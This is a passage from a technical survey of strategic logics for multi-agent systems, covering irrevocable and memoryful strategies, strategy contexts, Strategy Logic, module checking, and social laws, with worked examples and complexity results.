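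The same three authors discuss an operating system in *Strategic Commitment and Release in Logics for Multi-Agent Systems* (2008). Its designer wants an algorithm for the system under which no group of processes can cause a crash, and writes ⟨⟨os⟩⟩G ¬⟨⟨all⟩⟩F crash. In ATL the inner operator frees the operating system along with everyone else, so the formula is true only if no run whatsoever leads to a crash. In IATL it is true exactly when the operating system has a strategy that prevents crashes. (ATL can express this particular requirement too, but without nesting, as ⟨⟨os⟩⟩G ¬crash.)

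Strategies with perfect recall need a different kind of update, since they may prescribe different actions on two visits to the same state. Ågotnes and colleagues first unfold the model into a tree whose states are the histories of the original. Every state of the tree has exactly one history, so a memoryless strategy on the tree amounts to a perfect-recall strategy on the original model. Applying IATL to the tree gives the memory-based variant, MIATL. In ATL under full observation, memory makes no difference, but here it does:

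| Formula, evaluated in s | ATL | IATL | MIATL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬p) | true | false | false |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬p) | true | false | true |

The formula in the bottom row requires agent a to stay once and then leave. In ATL, a can do this by switching strategies after the first step, and in MIATL by committing from the outset to the plan "stay, then leave", but IATL allows neither.

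### What commitment distinguishes

Irrevocable strategies also reveal differences between models that no ATL formula can detect. Suppose the first step always leads to a corridor, where agent 2 chooses the left or the right room. In either room, agent 1 switches a lamp on or off. The rooms satisfy the same propositions and offer the same options. Now consider this formula at the start:

⟨⟨1⟩⟩X(⟨⟨2⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X lit ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬lit)

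The formula is true in both IATL and MIATL. Agent 1 commits to switching the lamp on in the left room and off in the right one, and agent 2 then controls the lamp by choosing a room. If we replace the two rooms with a single room that both of agent 2's choices lead to, the formula becomes false. Agent 1 has to commit to one action there, and memory does not help, because histories record states and there is only one way to reach the room. Every ATL formula has the same truth value at the start of the two-room and one-room models. Ågotnes and colleagues use a pair of models with this structure to prove that ATL cannot express ability under irrevocable strategies.

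Some of ATL's laws fail in IATL. In coalition logic, if φ is a possible next outcome, all agents together can ensure φ. This principle remains true in IATL for basic propositions, but it fails if φ means "all agents together can make p true next, and they can also make it false". In the stay-or-leave model, φ holds in s as long as a has made no commitment, so it is a possible next outcome. But when a commits to a strategy to reach it, only one run remains and φ is false. A law that holds for basic propositions may therefore fail for complex formulas, which makes the logic harder to axiomatise.

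Agents who have committed have no choices left, so we can simplify a formula by deleting them from every coalition further inside it. The stay-or-leave formula then reduces to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(p ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬p), which no model satisfies because it requires p to hold forever and to fail at the next step.

### What it costs to check

ATL's method, which evaluates the innermost subformulas first, gives wrong answers when strategies are irrevocable, because whether the courier can get inside depends on what the doorkeeper has committed to. The algorithm that Ågotnes and colleagues sketched in 2007 labels the inner subformula in the original model before it removes any actions, so it would return "false" for the courier formula above. A correct algorithm has to first guess a strategy for the outer coalition, remove the actions that strategy rules out, and then evaluate the rest of the formula in the smaller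 model.

Their paper places IATL model checking in Δ2P and proves it NP-hard. The hardness proof relies on a chosen strategy staying in force, so that the rest of the formula can test properties of the strategy, in particular whether it is uniform. Deciding whether a uniform strategy exists is already NP-hard for a single agent with a reachability goal.

In a note they later added at the top of the paper, the three authors limit these complexity results to formulas in positive normal form, where negation applies only to basic propositions. This excludes the operating-system formula, which has a negation in front of a strategic operator. Without such negations, the algorithm only has to find strategies that work, and it can guess them. A negated strategic operator requires it to find a strategy for the outer coalition that leaves the inner coalition without any successful strategy, so it must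 test each guess against every strategy the inner coalition could use. Negation does not cause this problem in plain ATL, because the set of states satisfying the inner formula does not depend on the strategy guessed for the outer coalition. Further negations add further alternations between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy", and PSPACE covers any number of them. In the 2008 paper, Ågotnes and colleagues expected the memoryless version to be PSPACE-complete, based on results for a related logic, but left the memory-based version open.

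### Which reading fits

Revocable ability describes what an agent could still do, while irrevocable ability describes what an agent committed to a strategy will be able to do. If a guard wants to know whether a prisoner who sits quietly could still escape, the revocable reading is the right one, since sitting quietly is only a current intention. The irrevocable reading fits better if a strategy stands for an installed program or controller. For example, an operating system that changed its algorithm at run time might lose the guarantee that its designer chose the algorithm for.

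Revocable strategies also have a precedent in ordinary logic. The formula ∃x(x = 1 ∧ ∃x x = 0) is true in arithmetic because the inner quantifier gives x a new value. Ågotnes and colleagues reply that two occurrences of the same variable need not refer to the same object, whereas two occurrences of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ both seem to refer to the strategy that a will actually carry out. They accept the drawback that, with irrevocable strategies, the truth of a formula depends on the commitments in force as well as on the model and the state.

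Broersen's *CTL.STIT* (2010) gives a different reason for keeping track of agents' strategies. Engineers often verify one component on the assumption that others behave correctly, as in "if agent 1 keeps the channel open, agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement". ATL can express what agent 1 *can* do but not what it *is doing*, so an engineer using the ATL model checker Mocha has to build the assumption into the model. Broersen instead evaluates formulas relative to a state, a run and the strategies all agents are currently following, so an ordinary "if … then" can express the assumption.

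Permanent commitment is too strict for many purposes, as its inventors conceded within a year. In the lamp example, agent 1's operator concerns only the next state, yet the formula is true because of what agent 1 has committed to do two steps after that. The 2008 paper considers strategies that commit an agent only as far as the goal requires. For a next-step goal, the agent commits only to one action in the current state. This makes the lamp formula false. The resource formula stays false, as in IATL, because its outer goal is "always", so the commitment never ends.

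Automatic release is a problem for "eventually" goals. The paper's example is two researchers who promise to work on nothing else until they have submitted their joint paper. In ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ, the subformula φ is both the goal and everything that remains to be evaluated, so releasing C once φ holds changes nothing. If φ combines a current goal with a statement about later abilities, the semantics does not determine which part should end the commitment. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore prefer to write the release into the formula. In one proposal, ⟨⟨C/θ⟩⟩ψ means that C has a strategy that ensures ψ if C follows it until θ becomes true and then drops it.

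### Keeping the history instead

A nested operator in ATL* discards the past as well as the strategy, so its goal is evaluated on runs that begin in the current state. *Relentful Strategic Reasoning in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Mogavero, Murano and Vardi, 2010; journal version 2016) restores the past but still lets agents choose new strategies. In its memoryful ATL*, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true after a history if A has a strategy from that point on such that every resulting run satisfies ψ when evaluated from the start of the history.

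Suppose a has just left s for t. The history is s, t, and the only possible run is s, t, t, t, …

| Nested formula after s, t | ATL* (judged on t, t, t, …) | Memoryful ATL* (judged on s, t, t, t, …) |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p | false | true |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬p | true | false |

Memoryful ATL* lets a goal change with events. For example, a robot should deliver a parcel if no alarm ever sounds, and otherwise return to base. As a condition on runs, this goal is (G ¬alarm ∧ F delivered) ∨ (F alarm ∧ F base). If the goal is nested and evaluated some time after an alarm, ATL* lets the robot satisfy it by delivering the parcel, provided no new alarm sounds. In memoryful ATL*, the earlier alarm still counts, so the robot must go to base if it has not yet been there. "Relentful" refers to agents' ability to relent, or give up one goal for another, in light of what has happened.

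Judging formulas from the start of the run makes it awkward to describe what comes next. After a has stayed once, the memoryful formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬p is false in s even though a can still leave, because X points to the second state of the whole run, which is the current state, where p holds. The logic therefore needs a way to mark the present moment. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Memoryful Branching-Time Logic* (2006), had already introduced judging from the start for CTL*, the version of ATL* with only the quantifiers "on some run" and "on every run". They found that their logic is as expressive as CTL* only because it can refer to the present.

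Past-time operators can achieve the same effect. *Results on Alternating-Time Temporal Logics with Linear Past* (Bozzelli, Murano and Sorrentino, 2018) uses a version of ATL* with past operators that evaluates a goal at the current moment but keeps the run's history. F⁻ p means that p holds now or held earlier, so the memoryful ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p becomes F⁻ p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p. Formulas without past operators mean the same here as in ATL*, and the stay-or-leave formula is true again. Mogavero and colleagues proved that memoryful quantification and past operators are equivalent.

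Neither adds expressiveness to ATL*, but both can make formulas exponentially shorter. An example is the requirement that any state which agrees with the first state of the run on p₁, …, pₙ also agrees with it on p₀. With past operators, the formula can refer back to the first state, and its length grows in proportion to n. Without them, its length must be exponential in n. Bozzelli and colleagues derive this from an earlier result about single runs. They also prove an exponential gap in formula length between past operators that reach back to the start of the run and those that reach back only to the latest strategic operator.

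Model checking for memoryful ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*, but for the simpler logic CTL*, memoryful quantification raises the complexity from PSPACE to EXPSPACE. Bozzelli and colleagues also studied ATL with past operators, which lies strictly between ATL and ATL* in expressiveness. It can express "from the next state on, p will inevitably hold at two successive moments", which ATL cannot. Its model-checking problem is EXPTIME-complete, compared with P for ATL.

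Under partial observation, restoring the past also restores what agents have seen. In *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici study agents who keep their earlier observations at each nested operator. In the dark room example, a visitor who keeps these observations still knows the lamp's colour and has a strategy that is sure to work.

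## Formulas that store, combine and revise strategies (2007 to 2015)

A server controls a resource that several clients want to use. The designer needs a server strategy that never gives two clients access at once but leaves each client able to get access on its own. Consider a model with two clients. At each step, the server opens the resource to client 1, client 2 or both, and each client requests access or waits. A client has access in the next state if it made a request while the resource was open to it. The model has four states, defined by who has access (nobody, client 1, client 2 or both), and twelve joint actions in each state.

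An obvious attempt to write the requirement in ATL is this formula, evaluated when nobody has access:

⟨⟨server⟩⟩G(¬(access₁ ∧ access₂) ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F access₁ ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F access₂)

The formula is false because the operator ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ discards the server's strategy. For it to be true, client 1 would have to be able to get access even if the server only ever opened the resource to client 2. If we add the server to the inner coalitions, as in ⟨⟨server, 1⟩⟩F access₁, the formula becomes too weak, because it is then true even of a server whose strategy never lets client 2 in, as long as the server could switch to one that does.

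The server's strategy has to stay in force while a client chooses. Irrevocable strategies achieve this, but they also stop an agent from ever choosing again. Brihaye, Da Costa and colleagues (2009), in *ATL with Strategy Contexts and Bounded Memory*, introduced a logic that stores strategies and lets a formula replace them for some agents and not for others. In this logic, ATLsc, the requirement is:

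⟨·server·⟩G(¬(access₁ ∧ access₂) ∧ ⟨·1·⟩F access₁ ∧ ⟨·2·⟩F access₂)

This formula is true because the server can open the resource to the two clients in turn, so a client that keeps making requests gets in within two steps. The server needs memory to do this, since a memoryless server would do the same thing whenever nobody has access. If it opened the resource to both clients, they might get in together, and if it opened it only to client 1, client 2 could never get in while client 1 waited. So memory matters in ATLsc even under full observation, unlike in ATL.

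### How a context changes

A strategy context consists of the strategies that some agents have already chosen and still follow. The truth of an ATLsc formula depends on the context as well as on the history. Two operators change the context:

- ⟨·A·⟩ψ is true in a context if coalition A has a strategy that ensures ψ while the agents outside A keep any strategies they have in the context. Agents with no strategy may act in any way. A's new strategy joins the context, overwriting any earlier strategies of its members, and ψ is evaluated in the result.
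- ·⟩A⟨·φ releases A: it removes the strategies of A's members from the context and then evaluates φ.

A stored strategy still depends on the whole history, so when the inner operator selects a strategy for client 1, the server continues its alternation instead of starting again. If a formula releases all agents before every strategic operator, it has the same meaning as in ATL*.

Overwriting makes it possible to express a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, treat the case where each agent a has a goal φₐ that it either achieves or not. An equilibrium exists if the following formula is true, where the conjunction ranges over all agents:

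⟨·all·⟩ ⋀ₐ (⟨·a·⟩φₐ → φₐ)

The outer operator assigns every agent a strategy. The inner one replaces a single agent's strategy while the others keep theirs, so the implication means that if an agent could reach its goal by switching, it already reaches it without switching. If strategies were irrevocable, the inner operator could not replace that agent's strategy.

Suppose the courier and the doorkeeper both want the courier to get inside. If the courier goes twice and the doorkeeper opens the door at the second step, both succeed, and this is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium if the courier never sets off and the doorkeeper never opens the door, because neither can change the outcome alone. We can exclude such equilibria by also requiring that all the goals φₐ hold.

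To describe agents with several goals of different value, Guelev (2026), in *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts*, adds an operator for saying that an agent prefers runs satisfying one condition to runs satisfying another. A translation removes the operator if each agent's preferences sort the runs into finitely many classes, each defined by a temporal formula. Existing algorithms for the starred version of ATLsc then apply, although a method designed for one kind of equilibrium may be faster.

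ATLsc can also distinguish models that ATL* cannot. In an example from Laroussinie and Markey, two players each choose one of three actions, and the table gives the next state.

| | 2 plays A | 2 plays B | 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plays A | start | left | left |
| 1 plays B | right | start | right |
| 1 plays C | right | left | start |

The formula ⟨·1·⟩(⟨·2·⟩X left ∧ ⟨·2·⟩X right) is true at the start, because player 1 can play C and leave player 2 free to go to either side. If we delete action C for both players, the formula becomes false. No ATL* formula changes truth value, because every state that can follow A can also follow C, so C does not help either player force anything.

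### Why single temporal operators are enough

ATLsc has the same restriction as ATL, that each strategic operator governs only one temporal operator, and its starred version ATL\*sc lifts it. In ATL the restriction reduces expressiveness, but every ATL\*sc formula has an equivalent in ATLsc. Take ⟨·1·⟩(F p ∧ F q) in a game between agents 1 and 2:

1. Make the opponent's choice explicit. With [·B·]φ as short for ¬⟨·B·⟩¬φ, "whatever strategy B adopts, φ holds", the formula becomes ⟨·1·⟩[·2·](F p ∧ F q).
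2. Both agents now have a strategy in the context. Each joint action has exactly one outcome, so only one run remains.
3. Put the empty coalition in front of each temporal operator: ⟨·1·⟩[·2·](⟨·∅·⟩F p ∧ ⟨·∅·⟩F q). Both parts concern the same run, so together they mean the same as F p ∧ F q.

In ATL, step 3 would change the meaning, since ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ discards the stored strategies and quantifies over all runs again. The general translation also keeps track of agents such as agent 2, which received a strategy only for the translation, and lets them choose again at the next strategic operator. The resulting formulas never use the release operator, so release adds convenience but no expressiveness. The translation fails if strategies must be memoryless, because an opponent with memory can produce runs that no memoryless strategy produces.

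### What stored strategies cost

As with irrevocable strategies, ATL's innermost-first algorithm does not work here. Laroussinie and Markey instead translate the problem into quantified CTL (QCTL), an extension of CTL in which ∃p φ means that we can attach the label p to some of the histories in such a way that φ becomes true. A strategy is a labelling of this kind, since it attaches an action to every history. The translation of ⟨·A·⟩ψ proceeds as follows:

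1. Choose action labels for each member of A, and check that every history has exactly one available action for each of them.
2. Mark the histories that can arise if every agent with a strategy in the context follows its labels.
3. Require ψ on every run that passes only through marked histories.

The labels of agents outside A stay in place, which keeps their strategies in force. To overwrite a strategy, we relabel the histories.

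Tree automata can solve the translated problem. An automaton handles "there is a strategy" easily by guessing labels, but "for every strategy" requires negating such a guess, which can make the automaton exponentially larger. Each alternation between the two can therefore add another exponential. Laroussinie and Markey prove that model checking is complete for k-EXPTIME, where time is bounded by a tower of k exponentials, if formulas have at most k nested strategic operators. This count excludes occurrences of ⟨·∅·⟩ that only refer to the strategies already in force. For ATL\*sc the tower is one level higher.

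With no limit on k, the problem is nonelementary, meaning that no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds its running time. Starting from 5, applying 2^n once gives 32, twice gives about 4.3 billion, and three times gives a number with more than a billion digits. The server formula and the equilibrium formula for goals such as F inside have only two levels. Checking formulas of this depth is in 2EXPTIME, the same complexity class as ATL* model checking.

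Restricting model checking to turn-based games does not lower its worst-case complexity, but restricting it to memoryless strategies makes it PSPACE-complete, because labels are then attached to the finitely many states instead of the histories. *Quantified CTL* (Laroussinie and Markey, 2014) finds the same contrast for QCTL. As the number of quantifier alternations grows, model checking moves up the polynomial-time hierarchy if labels belong to states, and up an exponential-time hierarchy if they belong to histories.

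Model checking under partial observation with perfect recall is undecidable even for ATL, but the known proof relies on agents that observe different things. *ATLsc with partial observation* (Laroussinie, Markey and Sangnier, 2015) proves that model checking remains decidable, even for ATLsc, if all agents share one observation relation. This assumption makes no difference when a single agent plays against all the others, because its strategy has to succeed whatever they do, regardless of what they can see.

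### Whether any model satisfies a formula

Before building a server, a designer may want to check whether a set of requirements is consistent, meaning that at least one game structure satisfies it. This satisfiability problem is EXPTIME-complete for ATL but undecidable for ATLsc. Troquard and Walther proved the undecidability for memoryless strategies in *On satisfiability in ATL with strategy contexts*, and the result carries over to every variant that Brihaye and colleagues had introduced.

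The proof uses an older modal logic that describes tables with n coordinates. Its formula ◇ᵢφ means that φ holds in some cell reachable from the current one by changing only coordinate i. In the corresponding game, agent i's action sets coordinate i, so a joint action picks out a cell and leads to a state where that cell's propositions hold. Then ⟨·i·⟩φ means the same as ◇ᵢφ, because agent i chooses again while everyone else's action stays fixed. Satisfiability in the older logic is undecidable for three or more coordinates. Some of its formulas hold only in infinite tables, so some ATLsc formulas hold only in infinite game structures.

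In *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts* (2013), Laroussinie and Markey identify two cases in which satisfiability is decidable, though still nonelementary. One is turn-based games, where marking one successor of each history at which the agent moves is enough to describe a strategy. The other is games with a fixed finite set of actions, where the algorithm can label each successor with the joint action that leads to it. In both cases, the translation into QCTL no longer requires the game's transitions to be known in advance.

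Restricting agents to memoryless strategies makes model checking easier, but it makes satisfiability undecidable, even for turn-based games. The proof describes an infinite grid in which one player chooses a tile for each cell. A memoryless strategy assigns the same tile to a cell whichever route led there, so a formula can require neighbouring tiles to match. No algorithm can decide whether a given set of tiles can fill the grid this way. Laroussinie, Markey and Sangnier found that satisfiability also becomes undecidable for turn-based games when agents share a partial observation.

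### Strategy Logic: strategies as variables

A context holds at most one strategy per agent, and a strategy that has been overwritten is lost. Strategy Logic (SL) gives strategies names, so that a formula can return to them. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced it in 2007 for turn-based games with two players, and Mogavero, Murano and Vardi extended it to game structures with any number of agents in 2010. As *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) explains, the logic separates choosing a strategy from applying it:

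- ∃x φ means that there is a strategy x for which φ is true. ∀x φ means that φ is true for every strategy x.
- (a, x)φ means that φ is true if agent a follows x from now on, in place of any strategy it followed before.

A temporal operator may appear only where every agent has a strategy, so it always describes a single run. In a game between agents 1 and 2, the ATL formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F p becomes ∃x∀y(1, x)(2, y)F p.

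Counterfactual ATL, a logic from 2005, could already name particular strategies. With a variable that ranges over all strategies, a formula can go further and assert that a suitable one exists. Laroussinie and Markey also point out that researchers had studied the earlier logics with explicit strategies only in the memoryless case.

For two agents with goals φ₁ and φ₂, this SL formula expresses that a Nash equilibrium exists:

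∃x∃y(1, x)(2, y)[(∃z(1, z)φ₁ → φ₁) ∧ (∃z(2, z)φ₂ → φ₂)]

Agent 1 follows strategy x and agent 2 follows strategy y. In the first conjunct, agent 1 tries an alternative z while agent 2 keeps to y, and in the second, agent 2 tries an alternative while agent 1 keeps to x. Suppose each agent shows heads or tails, agent 1 wants the coins to match at the next step, and agent 2 wants them to differ. The formula is false because, for any x and y, one agent loses and could have won by showing the other side. The game has an equilibrium if the agents can choose at random, but strategies in SL are deterministic.

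Names also allow two agents to share a strategy. The formula ∃x(1, x)(2, x)G ¬collision means that two robots can run the same program and never collide. Sharing would mean little in a turn-based game, where the agents never choose in the same state. SL can express everything ATLsc can, and *Towards an Updatable Strategy Logic* (Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil, 2013) cites a proof that SL can express more.

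Model checking for SL is nonelementary too. The translation into QCTL works as before, except that each set of action labels belongs to a variable instead of an agent. Satisfiability is undecidable in general but decidable in the same two cases as for ATLsc.

Restricted versions of SL are easier to check. The tool MCMAS-SL[1G] implements the one-goal fragment, in which each temporal condition has its own block of quantifiers and bindings for all the agents, and no strategy carries over from one block to the next. Model checking for this fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete, as for ATL*.

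The simple-goal fragment, which Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues introduced in 2019, also limits each block to one temporal operator. It can still express more than ATL. For example, ∃x∀y∃z(1, x)(2, y)(3, z)F p means that agent 1 has a strategy such that, for every strategy of agent 2, agent 3 has one that leads to p. Model checking is nevertheless P-complete, as for ATL. The fixed-point method still works if Pre quantifies over actions in the same order as the formula quantifies over strategies. In this example, agent 1 must have an action such that, for every action of agent 2, agent 3 has one that leads into the target set.

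Neither fragment can express the server requirement in the form given above, because the server's strategy would have to stay in force inside a second block. The equilibrium formula is also outside both fragments, because the same x and y are tested against several goals under different bindings. The fragments take less computation to check because they leave out stored strategies, which these examples rely on.

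### Refining a strategy without revoking it

When an agent in SL or ATLsc adopts a new strategy, it drops the old one. In practice, an agent often keeps its plan and makes it more specific. A driver who has decided to stay on the motorway can later decide to use the left lane without revoking the first decision. Chareton and colleagues designed Updatable Strategy Logic (USL) for such cases by making two changes to SL.

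USL changes the models by treating an action as a set of possible next states, several of which may remain open even after all agents have acted. It also changes binding, so that (a ▷ x) adds x to the strategies that a already follows, and a separate operator, (a ⋫ x), revokes x. An agent that follows several strategies at once moves to a state that all of them allow. If two strategies have no next state in common, the earlier one prevails. A formula that requires an agent to follow two contradictory strategies is therefore false. If the later one prevailed instead, adding a strategy could silently revoke another.

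In the resource example of Ågotnes and colleagues, an agent a could stay able to get control of a single-use resource only by never using it. What a needs is an ability that survives its own use, which Chareton and colleagues call a *sustainable capability*. This formula requires it for both getting and declining control:

∃x(a ▷ x)G(∃y(a ▷ y)X control ∧ ∃y(a ▷ y)X ¬control)

Two models, each with a single agent a, differ in whether a resource can be reused. In both, a starts in the state "ready" and has three actions there: hold, which leads back to "ready"; take, which leads to the state "using", where a controls the resource; and an open action, which can lead to either state. If the resource is reusable, a has the same three actions in "using". If it works only once, "using" leads to "spent", where a stays forever.

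With the reusable resource, agent a can adopt the strategy x of always choosing the open action. Since x allows both "take" and "hold", a can refine x by adding either one at any moment, so the formula is true. The formula covers the moments after a has used the resource, because those histories are among the outcomes of x.

With the single-use resource, any suitable x must leave both options open in the ready state, since otherwise one of the two refinements would be impossible. Some outcome of x therefore reaches "using", where a can no longer get control at the next step, so the formula is false.

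The table compares this with the other ways of treating the inner choice.

| When a chooses again | Single-use resource | Reusable resource |
|---|---|---|
| it drops the old strategy (ATL, SL) | true | true |
| it has no choice left (irrevocable) | false | false |
| it refines the old strategy (USL) | false | true |

The two resources differ here only in refinement. Chareton and colleagues show that SL cannot express this kind of sustained control, even on models where an action can lead to several next states. A single agent whose actions each have exactly one outcome can never have such control, because its first strategy already determines every later step.

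Every SL formula and model translates into USL, so model checking for USL is also nonelementary. It remains decidable on finite models because a strategy that selects one of finitely many sets is still a labelling of histories.

*Nondeterministic Strategies and their Refinement in Strategy Logic*, by De Giacomo, Maubert and Murano, expresses refinement by extending SL rather than defining a new logic with its own binding rules. The extension adds strategies that permit a set of actions after each history, all of which should be winning, and an operator for "x refines y". An engineer can then start from a strategy that permits every safe action and check whether some refinement of it also reaches a target. Model checking is no harder than for SL itself.

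## Social laws and norms that remove actions (from 2007)

An agent that commits to a strategy gives up its other actions by choice. Someone outside the game can also remove actions, as when a regulator closes a road or an operator withdraws a permission. Logicians first studied whether a property still holds no matter which actions the environment removes, and later whether a designer can make a property hold by choosing which actions to remove.

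### Surviving every pruning

Orna Kupferman, Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper called the first of these problems *module checking* (journal version 2001). A module is a system together with its environment, such as a machine and its customers. We unfold the model into the tree of its histories. After each history where it is the environment's turn to move, the environment may close off any set of branches, as long as at least one stays open. The module *reactively* satisfies a formula if the formula is true in every tree that this pruning can produce.

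*Module Checking of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga and Murano, 2015) gives the example of a coffee machine whose customers order black or white coffee. The CTL formula EF black, which means "on some run, the machine eventually delivers black coffee", is true in the unpruned tree. It is false in the pruned tree where customers never order black, so the machine does not reactively satisfy it. Nor does the machine reactively satisfy the negation, since other customers do order black.

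Module checking and ATL model checking can give different results when a formula contains several operators, although researchers for years took the first to be a special case of the second. They agree on EF black, which is false in module checking, just as ⟨⟨machine⟩⟩F black is false in ATL. In module checking, a closed branch stays closed for the rest of the formula, as with irrevocable strategies, whereas in ATL the environment is free to choose again at each operator. The environment in module checking may also leave several branches open, while an ATL strategy selects a single action.

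In a second version of the machine, a brewer pours the coffee and another agent adds the milk. The formula AG ¬white-order → ⟨⟨brewer⟩⟩F black means that if no customer ever orders white, the brewer alone can ensure black coffee. In a single ATL check, this is true only because customers can order white in the full model, which makes the "if" part false. The formula with the two colours exchanged is true in ATL for the same reason. In module checking, the original formula is true because the brewer can serve customers who only order black, while the exchanged one is false because white coffee needs milk.

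The reactive definition fixes the pruning before the coalition chooses a strategy, which can give the coalition too much information. Suppose an agent goes to one of two counters, and the environment then decides whether that counter serves it. The formula "if one of the counters is certain to serve the agent, the agent can get served" is true in every pruned tree, because the agent's strategy may depend on what the environment will do later. Jamroga and Murano therefore propose a *proactive* definition, which makes the formula false by requiring the agent to choose the same strategy after the same history in all the trees.

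Reactive module checking is EXPTIME-complete for ATL and 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL*. For formulas of bounded length, both problems are P-complete, as in ordinary model checking. But if the environment sees only part of the state, both are EXPTIME-complete even for formulas of bounded length.

### A law for two trains

Wiebe van der Hoek, Mark Roberts and Michael Wooldridge brought social laws into ATL in *Social Laws in Alternating Time* (2007). Each law consists of an objective, which is an ATL formula, and a constraint, which specifies which actions each agent may not take in each state. To implement the law, we delete every transition that involves a forbidden action. The law is *effective* if the objective is true in the resulting model. For a given objective, the designer needs only one constraint that makes the law effective.

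Suppose an eastbound and a westbound train share a tunnel. Each train is away, waiting at the entrance or in the tunnel. At each step, each train either idles or moves to the next position, going from the tunnel back to "away". If both trains are in the tunnel, they crash and the system stays in that state. The model has nine states.

When both trains are away, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash is false because both might move twice. Three prohibitions make it true. The eastbound train may not move when both trains are waiting, and neither train may enter the tunnel when the other is inside. But a law that bans all movement would meet this objective too. The designer therefore adds that each train must always be able to get into the tunnel safely by its own efforts:

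⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(¬crash ∧ ⟨⟨east⟩⟩F east-in ∧ ⟨⟨west⟩⟩F west-in)

Here "east-in" means that only the eastbound train is in the tunnel, and "west-in" means that only the westbound train is. The three prohibitions do not meet this objective, because the westbound train may wait at the entrance forever while the eastbound train has to give way. Five further prohibitions solve the problem by banning idling in the tunnel and banning the westbound train from idling when both trains are waiting. The table lists all the states the complete law affects.

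| East | West | East may | West may |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | idle | move |
| waiting | in tunnel | idle | move |
| in tunnel | waiting | move | idle |
| in tunnel | away | move | idle or move |
| away | in tunnel | idle or move | move |

Under the law, if both trains are waiting, the westbound train must go through the tunnel and leave before the eastbound train can enter. Although the law only removes actions, each train gains an ability. Without the law, when both trains are away, the eastbound train cannot ensure that it gets into the tunnel safely, because the westbound train might enter at the same moment or stop inside.

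In *social laws anti social behaviour*, van der Hoek and colleagues study what agents can ensure when some obey a law and others do not. In the train example, there is no crash if the eastbound train obeys, because it never enters the tunnel while the other train is waiting or inside, and it leaves after one step. It is not enough for only the westbound train to obey, because it has to move when both trains are waiting, and a disobedient eastbound train can move at the same time. If only the eastbound train obeys, it is no longer guaranteed passage, because the westbound train may stop in the tunnel.

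### Leaving every agent an action

A social law must leave every agent at least one action in every state. Otherwise, some states would have no joint action and therefore no next state, and statements about every run could be true merely because there were no runs.

Van der Hoek and colleagues exclude laws that forbid an agent every action in some state. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, instead treat such a law as void for that agent in that state. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, keep this rule when they relate social laws to updates that revoke actions. A third solution is to add a do-nothing action that no law may forbid.

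Laws that forbid joint actions also conflict with the assumption in game structures that agents choose independently. If each train may move but both may not move at once, each train's legal options depend on the other's choice. *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) therefore keeps the forbidden joint action but redirects it to the current state, so if both waiting trains try to move, both remain waiting.

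### Checking a law and finding one

We can check whether a law is effective in polynomial time by deleting the forbidden transitions and running the ATL algorithm, and the problem is P-complete. Finding an effective law is harder. In the train model, a law can leave each of the two trains both actions or either one, which gives nine possibilities in each of the nine states and 9⁹ laws (about 387 million). A law is short enough to guess and quick to check, so deciding whether an effective one exists is in NP. Van der Hoek and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, the same complexity that Shoham and Tennenholtz found in 1995 for simpler laws outside ATL.

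Listing states one by one is impractical in a large model. In the logic of Galimullin and Kuijer, a law gives a formula for an agent and an action, and the agent may take that action only where the formula is true. The formula may itself be about abilities, as in the law "each train may move only where ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬crash is true", where the formula means that no crash is possible at the next step. This law prevents crashes but is too strict, because once both trains are waiting, neither may ever move again.

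Laws can also be combined. One combination allows whatever either law allows, another allows only what both allow, and a third applies one law and then evaluates the conditions of the other in the changed model. Model checking remains P-complete, and deciding whether suitable laws exist remains NP-complete, even if the objective involves several unknown laws at once. To prove membership in NP, Galimullin and Kuijer had to show that if suitable laws exist, some contain only formulas short enough to guess. They do this by proving that whenever some formula distinguishes two states, a formula of polynomial size also does, if repeated subformulas count only once.

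### Norms that punish

A system can make a violation impossible, which researchers call *regimentation*. For example, it can let only authorised users log in. It can also allow the violation and impose a sanction, such as a fine. Bulling and Dastani extend game structures with both kinds of norm.

Recording a sanction requires extra states. Suppose the eastbound train has to pay a fine if it moves when both trains are waiting. If the westbound train idles, the next state is "east in tunnel, west waiting". But the eastbound train can also reach this state lawfully, by entering just as the westbound train arrives at the entrance. If we labelled the state "fined", we would punish lawful entry as well. Instead, we add a copy of the state, label the copy "fined", and redirect the unlawful transition to it. The copy has the same outgoing transitions as the original. Each state in which the offence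 can end needs such a copy. If the record has to last, we need a second copy of the whole model. Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, express such changes to the model in the formula itself.

A fine leaves agents' abilities unchanged, so formulas that do not mention the fine keep their truth values. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash stays false if crashes are only fined. A fine's effect depends on what the agents want. Bulling and Dastani give each agent a list of conditions on runs, each with a numerical value, and consider the resulting Nash equilibria. A norm *weakly* implements an objective if some equilibrium satisfies it, and *strongly* implements it if all equilibria do.

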